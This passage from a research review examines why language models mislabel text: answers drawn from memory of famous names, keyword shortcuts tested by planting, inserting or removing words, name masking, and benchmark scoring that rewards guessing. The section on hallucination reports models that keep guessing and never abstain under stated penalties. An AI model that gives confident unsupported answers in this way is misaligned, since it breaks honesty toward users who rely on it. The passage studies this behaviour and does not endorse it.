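The applicant task also shows that the rate of memory shortcuts depends on the prompt. Luna gave remembered occupations only 4.4 points more often for famous names in this task, compared with 17.0 points in the labelling task, although the texts in both tasks didn't mention work.

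### Earlier models and inference

Researchers had found a similar problem in 2023. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied whether models judge that a premise implies a hypothesis because the hypothesis is already familiar. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B in three steps:

1. They asked the model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. The answer served as an estimate of whether the training data attested it, meaning that the data contained the statement in some form.
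2. They replaced the verb phrase of the premise with a random one that fitted the same kinds of names. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not.
3. They compared how often the model still answered "entailment" for attested and unattested hypotheses.

GPT-3.5 wrongly predicted entailment in 41.3% of cases when the hypothesis was attested and in 18.8% when it was not, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. In a manual check, 9.6% of the new premises did imply their hypotheses, so some answers counted as errors were correct.

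Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped. The rates fell to 39.0% and 17.6%, and the ratio stayed at 2.2.

Names seemed to trigger the memories. When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with other common names of the same type, which left the right answers unchanged, GPT-3.5's recall of real entailments fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. With rare names it fell less, to 66.5%. They conclude that models use names as "indices" to stored statements, and that having a lot of stored information about a name can make it harder for a model to reason about a new statement containing it.

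A random premise usually neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis, so this test is closer to cases where the text lacks the answer than to cases where it contradicts the model's memory. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) summarises how findings on contradictory texts have changed. A 2021 study found that models tended to answer from memory when researchers swapped names in a passage, while a 2024 study found that leading models readily accept contradictory evidence if it is coherent and convincing.

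Models also seem to have improved on texts that don't contain the answer. All three models in the 2023 study were influenced by memory, whereas two of the three in 2026 did not use it when labelling occupation, age and country. A one-sentence reminder also stopped Luna from using it, while an instruction had little effect on GPT-3.5. But it is easier to notice that a text about a choir gives no occupation than to judge whether one statement about George Bush implies another. No one appears to have repeated the random-premise test on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether they still rely on memory when making such inferences.

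### The namesake reminder and name masking

Wang and Song tested two ways to stop models from answering from memory. The namesake reminder tells the model that the person in the text may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure. Name masking replaces the name with "[PERSON]". With either method, Luna gave no occupations, ages or countries from memory when the text was silent on them, and its accuracy on these fields stayed at 99% or higher when the text supported an answer.

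The cost appeared in gender labelling. The table gives the accuracy on texts whose pronouns show the person's gender.

| Model | No safeguard | Namesake reminder | Name masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.8% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.9% | 77.7% | 100% |

Most of Luna's drop under the reminder came from answers that must be wrong genders, which rose from 6.1% to 11.1%. Wang and Song attribute the drop to excessive caution, but "cannot determine" answers rose only from 8.0% to 11.2%. Another drawback of the reminder is that it would be false in a news article about the real Tom Hanks.

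With masking, all three models labelled gender perfectly, but masking suits this task because the labels don't depend on who the person is. In relation extraction, names carry useful information, such as whether a place is a city or a country. *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on sentences whose relation differed from the one the model remembered. For example, when a sentence said that Bill Gates "went to Microsoft Building 99", GPT-3.5 chose "founder" instead of "visitor". Replacing names with bare placeholders stopped it from giving remembered relations, but F1 was only 37.9. When the prompt defined each placeholder with a few similar names, such as Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Steve Jobs, F1 was 71.8.

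The problem is older than generative models. *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction* (2020) reports that BERT usually did better when given only the two names than when given the full sentence with the names masked.

Masking also requires software that finds every name, and the rest of the text can still reveal who it is about. In finance, *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) removed company names from headlines so that GPT could not use what it already knew about a company. A headline about iPhone sales would still identify Apple. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) lists studies that also hide products, dates or more of the context. Hiding more removes more clues, but also more of the text that a model needs.

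Wang and Song also propose labelling each text twice, once with the name and once with the name masked, and using the masked label whenever the two differ. When the labels agree, the result is still the masked label, so the extra query never changes the final dataset. The query is still useful for measuring how much names affect the labels, based on how often the two differ. They differed for 12.5% of texts with Luna, 6.3% with Claude and 1.6% with Gemini.

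### Is a famous name a keyword?

Keyword overfocus means that a salient word determines the label even though the rest of the text supports a different one. The contradicted texts test this directly for famous names, and the name never determined the label. In the silent texts, the name did determine some of Luna's labels, but this was not keyword overfocus because the rest of the text didn't support any label.

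The name also worked differently from a typical keyword, which misleads a model because it often occurs with a class. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes how a model may label a relation as "country of residence" because the sentence contains "Switzerland", even if nobody in it lives there. Luna's occupation labels instead matched facts about particular people, and similar names did not produce them. The experiment measured only answers, so it can't show whether the model stores such facts differently from keyword associations.

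Gender labels in the same experiment did behave like responses to a keyword. When the text didn't state a person's gender, all three models often inferred it from the name, for both unknown and famous people. Luna did so in about a third of cases under the standard prompt. A first name can suggest a gender even if the model knows nothing about the person.

Party names can change how models label a text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models label 200 Austrian policy statements on immigration as positive, neutral or negative. Adding the name of the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 points more likely, while adding that of the far-right Freedom Party made it 15.9 points less likely. The models may have relied on memory of the parties' positions, or they may have associated the names more generally with praise or criticism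 of immigration.

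## How strong is the evidence that salient words decide the label?

Experiments clearly show that single words can influence a model's label. There is less evidence for keyword overfocus, where a single word overrides the rest of the text. The clearest cases come from old models given rigged prompts. The most thorough recent experiment suggests that models' apparent reliance on such words depends more on the benchmark than on the model.

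Neither Sun and colleagues' 2023 claim about ChatGPT nor Liu and colleagues' count of word-triggered errors is based on changing the word and running the model again. Experiments that do change the words use one of three designs.

| Design | Procedure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | Put a word in the demonstrations for one label, then in test texts with another label | The model learns a shortcut from the prompt | Researchers created the shortcut |
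| Insertion | Add a word to a text and compare the labels before and after | The word affects the label | The word may also change the right label |
| Removal | Delete a class of words, such as nouns, and measure how much accuracy survives | The remaining words are enough for many right answers | The model may not rely on those words when it has the full text |

### Planting a word in the demonstrations

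*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. All six models are now of historical interest. In the main tests, the models saw four labelled examples in the prompt, then classified the sentiment of reviews or detected offensive language in social media posts.

The researchers chose a label, such as "positive", and added a trigger to the end of the demonstrations with that label. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test reviews whose correct label was "negative". A model that has learned to link the trigger with "positive", instead of judging the review itself, will mislabel these reviews.

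Two controls support this reading. Accuracy changed by less than 5 points in all but one case when only the demonstrations contained the trigger, and by less than 4 points when only the test reviews contained it. The trigger therefore did little harm unless the model could connect it with a label.

In the extraction tests, the answer was a span of the input, such as a film director's name. In the demonstrations, a marker such as "##" surrounded the director's name, but in the test sentence it surrounded an actor's name. The table shows how many points each OPT model lost, averaged over four datasets for classification and over two datasets and two triggers for extraction.

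| Model | Classification, word trigger | Classification, sentence trigger | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 8.8 | 29.6 | 9.2 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 5.4 | 30.9 | 8.5 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 9.4 | 29.5 | 4.4 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 18.9 | 32.9 | 5.5 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, in both classification and extraction. The averages support this only for the word trigger, and mainly because of the largest model. With the sentence trigger, size made little difference, and in extraction the two larger models' scores fell less than those of the two smaller ones. The larger GPT-2 model's score fell more than the smaller one's in all six comparisons, but the smaller one scored only 50 to 52% even without a trigger, about the level of guessing, so it had little room to fall.

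GPT-2 Large's score on one set of film reviews fell from 63% to 22%, which the paper describes as much worse than random guessing. But in a two-label task, all the test reviews with a given trigger have the same correct label, so a model that always followed the trigger would score zero.

Whether the models made a mistake is also debatable. If every positive demonstration ends in "water" and no negative one does, labeling by sentiment and labeling by the word "water" fit the demonstrations equally well, and the prompt doesn't specify which rule the user means. A person would guess from the word "sentiment" that the review matters, but these models had little training in following instructions. More demonstrations reduced the drop.

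A trigger could arise by accident in an ordinary prompt. Writing style also worked as a trigger, for example when the demonstrations for one label were in Shakespearean English, so a developer who takes all the positive examples from one website and all the negative ones from another might create a similar shortcut. The trigger doesn't have to be repeated, since in prompts with eight demonstrations, a trigger in one of them lowered accuracy more than triggers in four.

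The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "acquired" shortcuts, which a model picks up from demonstrations, from "instinctive" ones, which it brings from training. Planting shortcuts in the demonstrations tests only the acquired kind. The claim that keyword overfocus is intrinsic to language models is about the instinctive kind, which researchers can test by changing the input text and giving no demonstrations.

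### Inserting a word in the text

In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) inserted words into short reports of political violence in Nigeria and Cameroon. The reports come from ACLED, a database that assigns each event to one of six categories, including battles, violence against civilians, and protests. Muki and Owolabi gave zero-shot prompts to four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They also tested two models they had fine-tuned on 81,104 African events from ACLED, the encoder AfroConfliBERT and the generative model AfroConfliLLAMA.

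The most disruptive insertions were delegitimising phrases, which condemn what someone did. For example, the researchers added "Unprovoked" to the start of a report that an armed group had killed a bike rider. For comparison, they made neutral edits, such as changing the day of the week or replacing "said" with "stated". The table shows how often each kind of edit changed a model's label. The neutral rates for Nigeria follow from the effect sizes Muki and Owolabi report.

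| Model | Cameroon, neutral edit | Cameroon, delegitimising phrase | Nigeria, neutral edit | Nigeria, delegitimising phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.7% | 10.0% | 5.3% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 17.5% | 10.5% | 23.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.3% | 32.5% | 0% | 26.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 34.2% |
| AfroConfliBERT (fine-tuned) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.9% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA (fine-tuned) | 13.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

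In Cameroon, delegitimising phrases changed 17.5% of Llama's labels, but neutral edits changed more than a quarter. The 17.5% may therefore reflect general instability rather than sensitivity to condemnation. Across the four open models, delegitimising phrases changed 26% of labels in Nigeria, while neutral edits changed 5%. In Cameroon the figures were 24% and 15%, so the evidence that the phrases themselves matter is much stronger for Nigeria.

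#### The 66.7% figure

The abstract gives flip rates of up to 66.7% in Cameroon and 34.2% in Nigeria, but these figures measure different things. The Nigerian figure is for one model, OLMo 2 7B, which changed its label after 13 of 38 delegitimising edits. The Cameroonian figure combines all six models' answers for one phrase, "violating human rights". Each model received that phrase only once in Cameroon, so the figure means four of six models changed their label for a single report. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 22.3% to 95.7%. For the same kind of edit, OLMo's rate in Cameroon was 37.5%, similar to its rate in Nigeria.

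The common phrases provide better evidence. In Nigeria, "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of 114 labels and "using excessive force" changed 19.3%, while neutral edits changed 4.4%. These differences are statistically significant, although the test assumes that six models' answers to the same report are independent. In Cameroon, the same two phrases changed 16.7% and 14.9% of labels, which is not significantly more than the 12.2% that neutral edits changed.

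#### Does the right label stay the same?

When an edit changes the model's label, that shows overfocus only if the correct label stays the same. In the bike rider example it probably does, since killing a passer-by is violence against civilians whether or not anyone provoked it. But Muki and Owolabi define battles as legitimate fighting between organised armed groups, and violence against civilians as illegitimate violence against people who are not fighting. Under those definitions, wording that condemns an attack can be evidence that the attack was violence against civilians.

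One of their own demonstrations, labeled "battle", reports that police killed a suspected Boko Haram fighter and arrested another. If the report said that the police did this "unprovoked" or while "violating human rights", a careful reader might reasonably wonder whether the dead man had been fighting at all. A model that switched to "violence against civilians" would be responding to the meaning of the phrase.

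Some of the other edits change the facts. The "negation" edits turn "killed" into "did not kill", and "arrested" into its opposite. Replacing a verb such as "attacked" with "engaged" can turn a one-sided attack into a fight between two sides. This replacement changed three of six labels in Cameroon, again apparently on a single report.

Edits that only add emphasis or name a source are safer tests, because they rarely change the correct category. Their effects were mostly smaller. In Nigeria, adding "violently" changed 7.7% of labels and adding "According to state media" changed 7.4%, neither significantly more than neutral edits. In Cameroon, adding "brutally" changed 26.2% of 42 labels, which is just significant (p = 0.045).

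The researchers chose reports with low ambiguity and spot-checked the edits for plausibility, but they don't report that anyone relabelled the edited reports. They also count every change of label as fragility, even a change from a wrong label to the right one. The open models were only 62 to 70% accurate on the full set of reports from Cameroon, so some changes may have been corrections.

The same question applies to the fine-tuned models. AfroConfliBERT did not change any labels in Cameroon, even when edits reversed what had happened, so its unchanged labels are not clear evidence of robustness. Its accuracy of 94 to 97% on unedited reports shows that it had learned the categories well. However, in a check of 20 reports, the most influential token was a verb such as "killed" in 60% of cases and a punctuation mark in the other 40%.

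A model's explanation does not reliably show whether a word influenced its label. When an inserted or replaced word changed the label, the open models' explanations usually contained new reasons, but only 8 to 18% of them identified the new word as the cause.

### Removing words

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted whole classes of words from natural language inference benchmarks. They tested eight language models in November 2026, along with fine-tuned encoders. Consider this pair, whose right label is "contradiction":

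- Premise: "The museum welcomed thousands of visitors in May."
- Hypothesis: "The museum has never had any visitors."

Without nouns, the premise becomes "The welcomed of in" and the hypothesis becomes "The has never had any". Nobody could tell how the two are related. But if hypotheses with "never" are usually contradictions in a benchmark, a system can still label this pair correctly.

Most results concern two benchmarks, MNLI and ANLI. In MNLI, which is older and widely used, negation words such as "not" and "never" are strong signs of contradiction. ANLI's annotators deliberately wrote hypotheses that fooled strong models, which leaves less room for such clues.

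#### How to measure what survives

Systems differ in how well they do on the full text, and even random guessing gets a third of three-way labels right. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore calculate the share of above-chance performance that a system retains:

R = 100 × (accuracy on the edited text − chance) / (accuracy on the full text − chance)

A fine-tuned RoBERTa got 87.8% of MNLI items right with the full text and 72.8% with the nouns removed. Chance is 33.3%, so R, the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model kept, is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72%.

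The researchers also corrected the scores of most of the language models, because without nouns some models give the same answer almost every time. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer for 87% of MNLI items. Judged by its actual answers, it retained only 22% of its above-chance performance. But its scores for the three possible answers still varied usefully between items, and subtracting each answer's average score over all items raised the figure to 49%. The corrected figures measure how much information a model extracts from the remaining words. A user who read only the answers would often see worse results.

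| System | MNLI without nouns | ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43% | 38% |

Every system that answers directly retained more on MNLI, with a range of 36 to 72% against 14 to 29% on ANLI.

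#### Memorised items

Models' robustness to missing words on MNLI doesn't seem to come from recognising its items, although the dataset has been online for years. The training data of the OLMo models is public, and in an earlier version of it the researchers found the premises of about 72% of items in the first round of ANLI, but only 21% in MNLI. If familiarity helped, ANLI should have been the more robust benchmark, but it wasn't. The researchers also compared items whose premises appeared in that data with items whose premises didn't. They did this for 80 combinations of model, dataset and edit. Only 7 showed a clear difference, and these went in both directions.

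They then built 368 new items. The premises came from Wikipedia text that people wrote after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, either in the style of MNLI or under instructions to avoid the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only items where the labels agreed. The final set had 168 items in the MNLI style, 148 without the usual clues, and 52 pairs of sentences from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

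None of the models could have memorised these items, yet all eight retained more without nouns on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37 to 57%). Keeping only nouns and verbs, which deletes "not", "never" and other grammatical words, reversed the order for all seven models tested this way, with 42 to 59% retained on the MNLI-style items and 62 to 74% on the cue-free ones. This reversal is strong evidence that the models were using the small grammatical words that MNLI's style makes informative.

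The new items have weaknesses. Most have only one volunteer's label, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the cue-free hypotheses are longer, which could affect how much survives a deletion. The difference was also small for some models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which retained 53% in one style and 49% in the other.

#### The benchmark or the model

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that these results reflect the benchmark more than the model. The contrast between MNLI and ANLI appears in small and large models, and in systems with very different training. They also trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis. It labeled 54.3% of MNLI items correctly, against 42 to 43% for ANLI. When part of a benchmark can be solved without the premise, a high score doesn't show whether a system compared the two sentences.

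For three models, removing the nouns reduced accuracy less on the MNLI items that this classifier could solve than on the others. The difference was 7.5 points for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-4o showed the opposite, losing 9.2 points more on the items the classifier could solve, and the other hosted models showed no reliable difference. On the new MNLI-style items, however, all eight models lost less accuracy on the items the classifier could solve, and the difference was statistically clear for seven.

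The known clues probably explain only part of the contrast. For the seven language models that answer directly, the gap averages 33 points between MNLI and ANLI but 14 between the two styles of new items. Models also retained 37 to 57% of their performance on the cue-free items, far more than on ANLI. Another likely reason is that ANLI's questions depend more on details. Deleting numbers left the open models with 96 to 98% of their performance on MNLI but only 65 to 71% on ANLI, so deleting nouns may also remove more of the information needed to label ANLI items.

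Without the premise, Muse Glimmer, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro retained more of their above-chance performance on ANLI than on MNLI, which doesn't fit the idea that ANLI's hypotheses contain few clues to the label. The models may be using world knowledge, since many ANLI items are based on Wikipedia. The researchers suggest a similar explanation for BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions on which models retained 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance without evidence passages. Accuracy that remains without the premise or passages can therefore come from memory as well as from keywords.

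The removal test doesn't show that keywords mislead models that have the full text. A person who had to label "The has never had any" would also guess from "never", and would stop guessing once the nouns were restored. With the full text, the models labeled 93 to 98% of the cue-free items correctly, so they could draw the inference without the usual cues. To test whether a cue overrides the rest of the text, researchers need items in which the cue suggests the wrong label, such as a hypothesis that contains "never" but still follows from the premise.

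### Larger models

The two OLMo 3 models offer the best comparison of sizes because they had the same training data. The larger model was better on the full text of ANLI, at 61.6% against 51.4%. But when nouns were removed, the two models depended on the remaining words to almost the same degree. The 7-billion and 32-billion versions retained 68% and 70% on MNLI, and 73% and 75% on the new MNLI-style items.

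This agrees with the OPT results for the sentence trigger, where model size made little difference, but not with those for the word trigger, which affected the largest model most. In their survey, Song and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models used shortcuts at least as much as smaller ones. They suggest that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from demonstrations, including misleading ones. That could explain why size matters in some planting tests but not in a removal test without demonstrations.

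### Models that reason before answering

Grok 4.7 was the only system in the removal test that reasons before it answers, and the only one with similar results on the two benchmarks. It retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, and got about half the items right on each with the nouns removed.

This is weak evidence that reasoning helps. Grok answered only 400 items per task, so its MNLI figure has a margin of sampling error of more than ten points. Grok is also less of an exception than Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest. They write that every other system retained at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral Large 3, which they also scored on its raw answers, retained 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI. On the new items, Grok followed the general pattern. It retained 50% in the MNLI style and 42% without the usual clues, and lost 23 points less on the MNLI-style items that the simple classifier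 could solve. A fairer test would run one model with and without reasoning, which isn't possible with Grok 4.7.

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) studied a related dependence on words, in causal reasoning rather than labelling. One of its benchmarks, CLadder, states some probabilities and asks, for example, whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring. Yu and Zhou replaced names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with placeholders such as X1 and X2 but kept the numbers the same, so a model that uses only the numbers should give the same answer. The table shows how many points of accuracy models lost with the placeholders.

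| Benchmark | Nine large models without reasoning, average | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasons first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 6.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| CRASS | 29.6 | 32.1 | 15.7 |
| e-CARE | 18.1 | 16.5 | 15.1 |

R1 lost less than the average on all three benchmarks, so reasoning may reduce the dependence on familiar words without removing it. About 20% of R1's outputs contained no usable answer, so its exact figures are uncertain. Model size again made no clear difference. On CLadder, five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters lost 7.6 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the nine large models.

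The larger losses on CRASS and e-CARE are hard to attribute to a fault in the models. These benchmarks test common sense, and Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in them with a placeholder. Someone who reads that X1 fell on X2 cannot use common sense to say what happened next, so the replacement removes some of the information needed to answer correctly. CLadder is a fairer test, but the replacement sometimes damages its questions too. In one published example, the numbers concern the chance of freckles, but the edited question asks about the placeholder for "treatment".

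Reasoning doesn't reliably improve labelling in general either. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared seven reasoning strategies on ten models and five text classification datasets and found that they didn't always help. It measured how well and how efficiently the strategies worked, not how much the models depended on keywords.

### Finding shortcuts and testing them

In each of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which words to plant, insert or remove. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, developed a method that also looks for the shortcuts. It has four steps:

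1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation". It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A program runs the code on the training data and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. The researchers look at texts where the pattern is present but the right label is a different one, and check whether the classifier still chooses the associated label unusually often.
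4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, and a second model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by enough, the pattern counts as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

The third step tests directly for the conflict that defines keyword overfocus. The fourth step resembles an insertion test in reverse, and it includes a check that Muki and Owolabi don't report, an audit of 100 accepted edits in which 94 preserved the right label.

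The method found ten patterns in MNLI, including negation in the hypothesis and words that the two sentences share. A fine-tuned BERT used nine of them and a fine-tuned RoBERTa used six. Neither classifier depended on the pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", even though it raised the odds of its associated label tenfold. A strong association in the data therefore doesn't by itself show that a model uses a keyword.

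The causal test found no shortcuts in sentiment classification. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 patterns in two sets of film reviews, and removing the patterns barely changed BERT's predictions. They had expected this, because words such as "wonderful" are how reviewers express a positive opinion. If an edit removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive, it has to express the praise in other words, so a classifier that recognizes praise will give the same label. Such words are therefore not shortcuts merely because they predict the label.

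*J-Miner* (2026) describes the decisions of fine-tuned language models as short rules. It tests these rules by deleting the words that a rule identifies as important and comparing the result with deleting the same number of random words. Across six two-label tasks, the targeted deletions moved the model's score in the predicted direction 12.45 percentage points more often than the random ones did. This shows that the chosen words affect the decision, but many of them may be words that should affect it.

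The causal results of *UNMASK* cover only BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, two small encoders that learned the shortcuts from labelled training data. The researchers also ran the first two steps on data about human preferences between chatbot answers, but did not test whether any model used the patterns they found. They did not apply the causal test to a generative model that labels text from a prompt, the kind of system the 2023 claim was about.

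## What causes these failures, and do they share a cause?

No single cause explains both failures. Scoring rules that reward guesses may explain why a model answers when the text supports no answer. Strong associations from training may explain which wrong answer it gives, and they are the most likely source of keyword overfocus. Researchers have traced some of these associations to particular parts of a network, but mostly in small models or models they had trained to make the error.

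### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models keep hallucinating partly because they are scored like students who lose nothing for a wrong answer, and so do best by never leaving a question blank. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining.

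A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2 points. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests open models on the same rule, uses 3.) Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state such a threshold in the instructions for each question. In the version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues again conclude that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing.

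Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt has had little effect on existing models. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 models answered 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions, and none ever abstained, though they got between 6% and 36% of the answers wrong. Even a model with 6% wrong would average −0.56 points per question under a penalty of 25 (0.94 − 0.06 × 25), while declining every question would score zero. Some models did abstain on harder, graduate-level science questions, but GPT-4o declined only 20.76% of these at a penalty of 100, where answering raises the expected score only above 99% confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering even when the prompt told them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to abstain.

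Models' lack of information about their own reliability can't fully explain this. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the probabilities GPT-4o gave its answers closely tracked how often it was wrong. It abstained more when its confidence was low, and even without being given a threshold, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. GPT-4o seems to have its own threshold and to shift it too little in response to a stated penalty.

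Models kept guessing after the rules changed, as one would expect if training on ordinary tests had taught them to guess. But none of these experiments trained a model under different scoring rules, so they don't show where the habit came from. The experiments also used exam-like questions, and the habit doesn't carry over to every structured task. On the pain transcripts of De and Pavuluri, most models declined to answer almost every time the form allowed it.

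### Facts with no pattern to learn

Kalai and colleagues give a separate explanation for errors that arise before any test, when a model learns to predict text. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A language model can do the second task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They then prove that

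error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of possible wrong ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. If a model is calibrated, answers with a probability of 30% are right 30% of the time. V/E is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. If the training data gives no way to tell right dates from wrong ones, a calibrated model must often write wrong ones. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

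This result covers only models that have not yet been trained further, for example to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

Medical codes are arbitrary in the way birthdays are, since nobody can work out a SNOMED CT number from the name of a disease. The theory therefore fits Born and colleagues' finding that models invented many codes when working from memory but almost none when the prompt supplied candidates. It fits less well with their finding that models invented codes hardly more often for rare concepts than for common ones. But they measured rarity by how often concepts occur in hospital summaries, which contain the phrases and not the codes, so the frequency of each code in the training data could be quite different.

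Most extraction errors need another explanation, because the answer is in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar case in which DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The model had all the information it needed but processed it badly. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and found one D.

### Why F1 rewards doubtful answers

Extraction benchmarks usually report F1, which does penalise wrong answers, but only mildly. Let T be the number of correct items a system returned, R the number of all items it returned, and G the number of items in the gold annotation. The formula for F1 then simplifies to

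F1 = 2T / (R + G)

Now suppose the system adds one more candidate, which has probability p of being right. On average, T grows by p, and R grows by 1. The new F1 is about 2(T + p) / (R + G + 1), which is higher than the old one if

p > T / (R + G) = F1 / 2

The result is approximate because a system does not know T and G while it runs. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove the general version, which is that for a classifier with calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1.

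At an F1 of 0.6, the threshold is 0.3, so adding a candidate that is 70% likely to be wrong leaves the expected F1 unchanged. The table starts with a system that returns 100 items, 60 of them correct, for a text with 100 gold items, and then adds ten candidates.

| Candidates added | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 60% | 0.600 |
| Ten, of which one is right | 55.5% | 61% | 0.581 |
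| Ten, of which three are right | 57.3% | 63% | 0.600 |
| Ten, of which five are right | 59.1% | 65% | 0.619 |

F1 cannot exceed 1, so the threshold cannot exceed 0.5. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, a threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a penalty of only 0.43 points for a wrong item, and the penalty stays below one point even for a nearly perfect system.

The threshold also depends on the other items in the same test. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the system should return a candidate with a 10% chance of being right if it is the most likely candidate in the whole set. If there are a great many others with a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3, and the system should drop any candidate with less than a one-third chance of being right.

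A system that can't tell good candidates from bad ones can get a higher F1 by returning all of them. If a threat report names 15 vulnerabilities and the attackers used only one, listing all 15 gives an F1 of 0.125, while picking one at random gives 0.067 on average. Lipton and colleagues warn of the same effect in a system that tags medical articles from a set of 26,853 subject terms. If the system has lost the features that identify a rare term, it has to assign that term very often to maximise the average F1 per term.

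The over-listing that Qian measured looks a lot like this strategy, but the models probably weren't following it. They reported high confidence, whereas a system using the strategy should report low confidence in its long shots. GPT-3's results on CoNLL 2003 are also mixed, since with random demonstrations it missed more names than it wrongly added. The F1 calculation shows that common scoring would favour over-extraction when a developer chooses a prompt, threshold or model, but not that scoring taught language models to over-extract. Neither Lipton and colleagues nor Kalai and colleagues tested that.

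### Associations between parts of the prompt and an answer

Incentives can explain why a model guesses, but not why it guesses "Elton John". Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, propose that a few tokens in the prompt can trigger an answer that the whole prompt rules out. They call such a set of tokens a subsequence. The tokens must keep their order but can have others between them. The strength of an association compares how often an answer appears when the subsequence is in the prompt with how often it appears in general:

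Ψ = log [P(answer, given the subsequence) / P(answer)]

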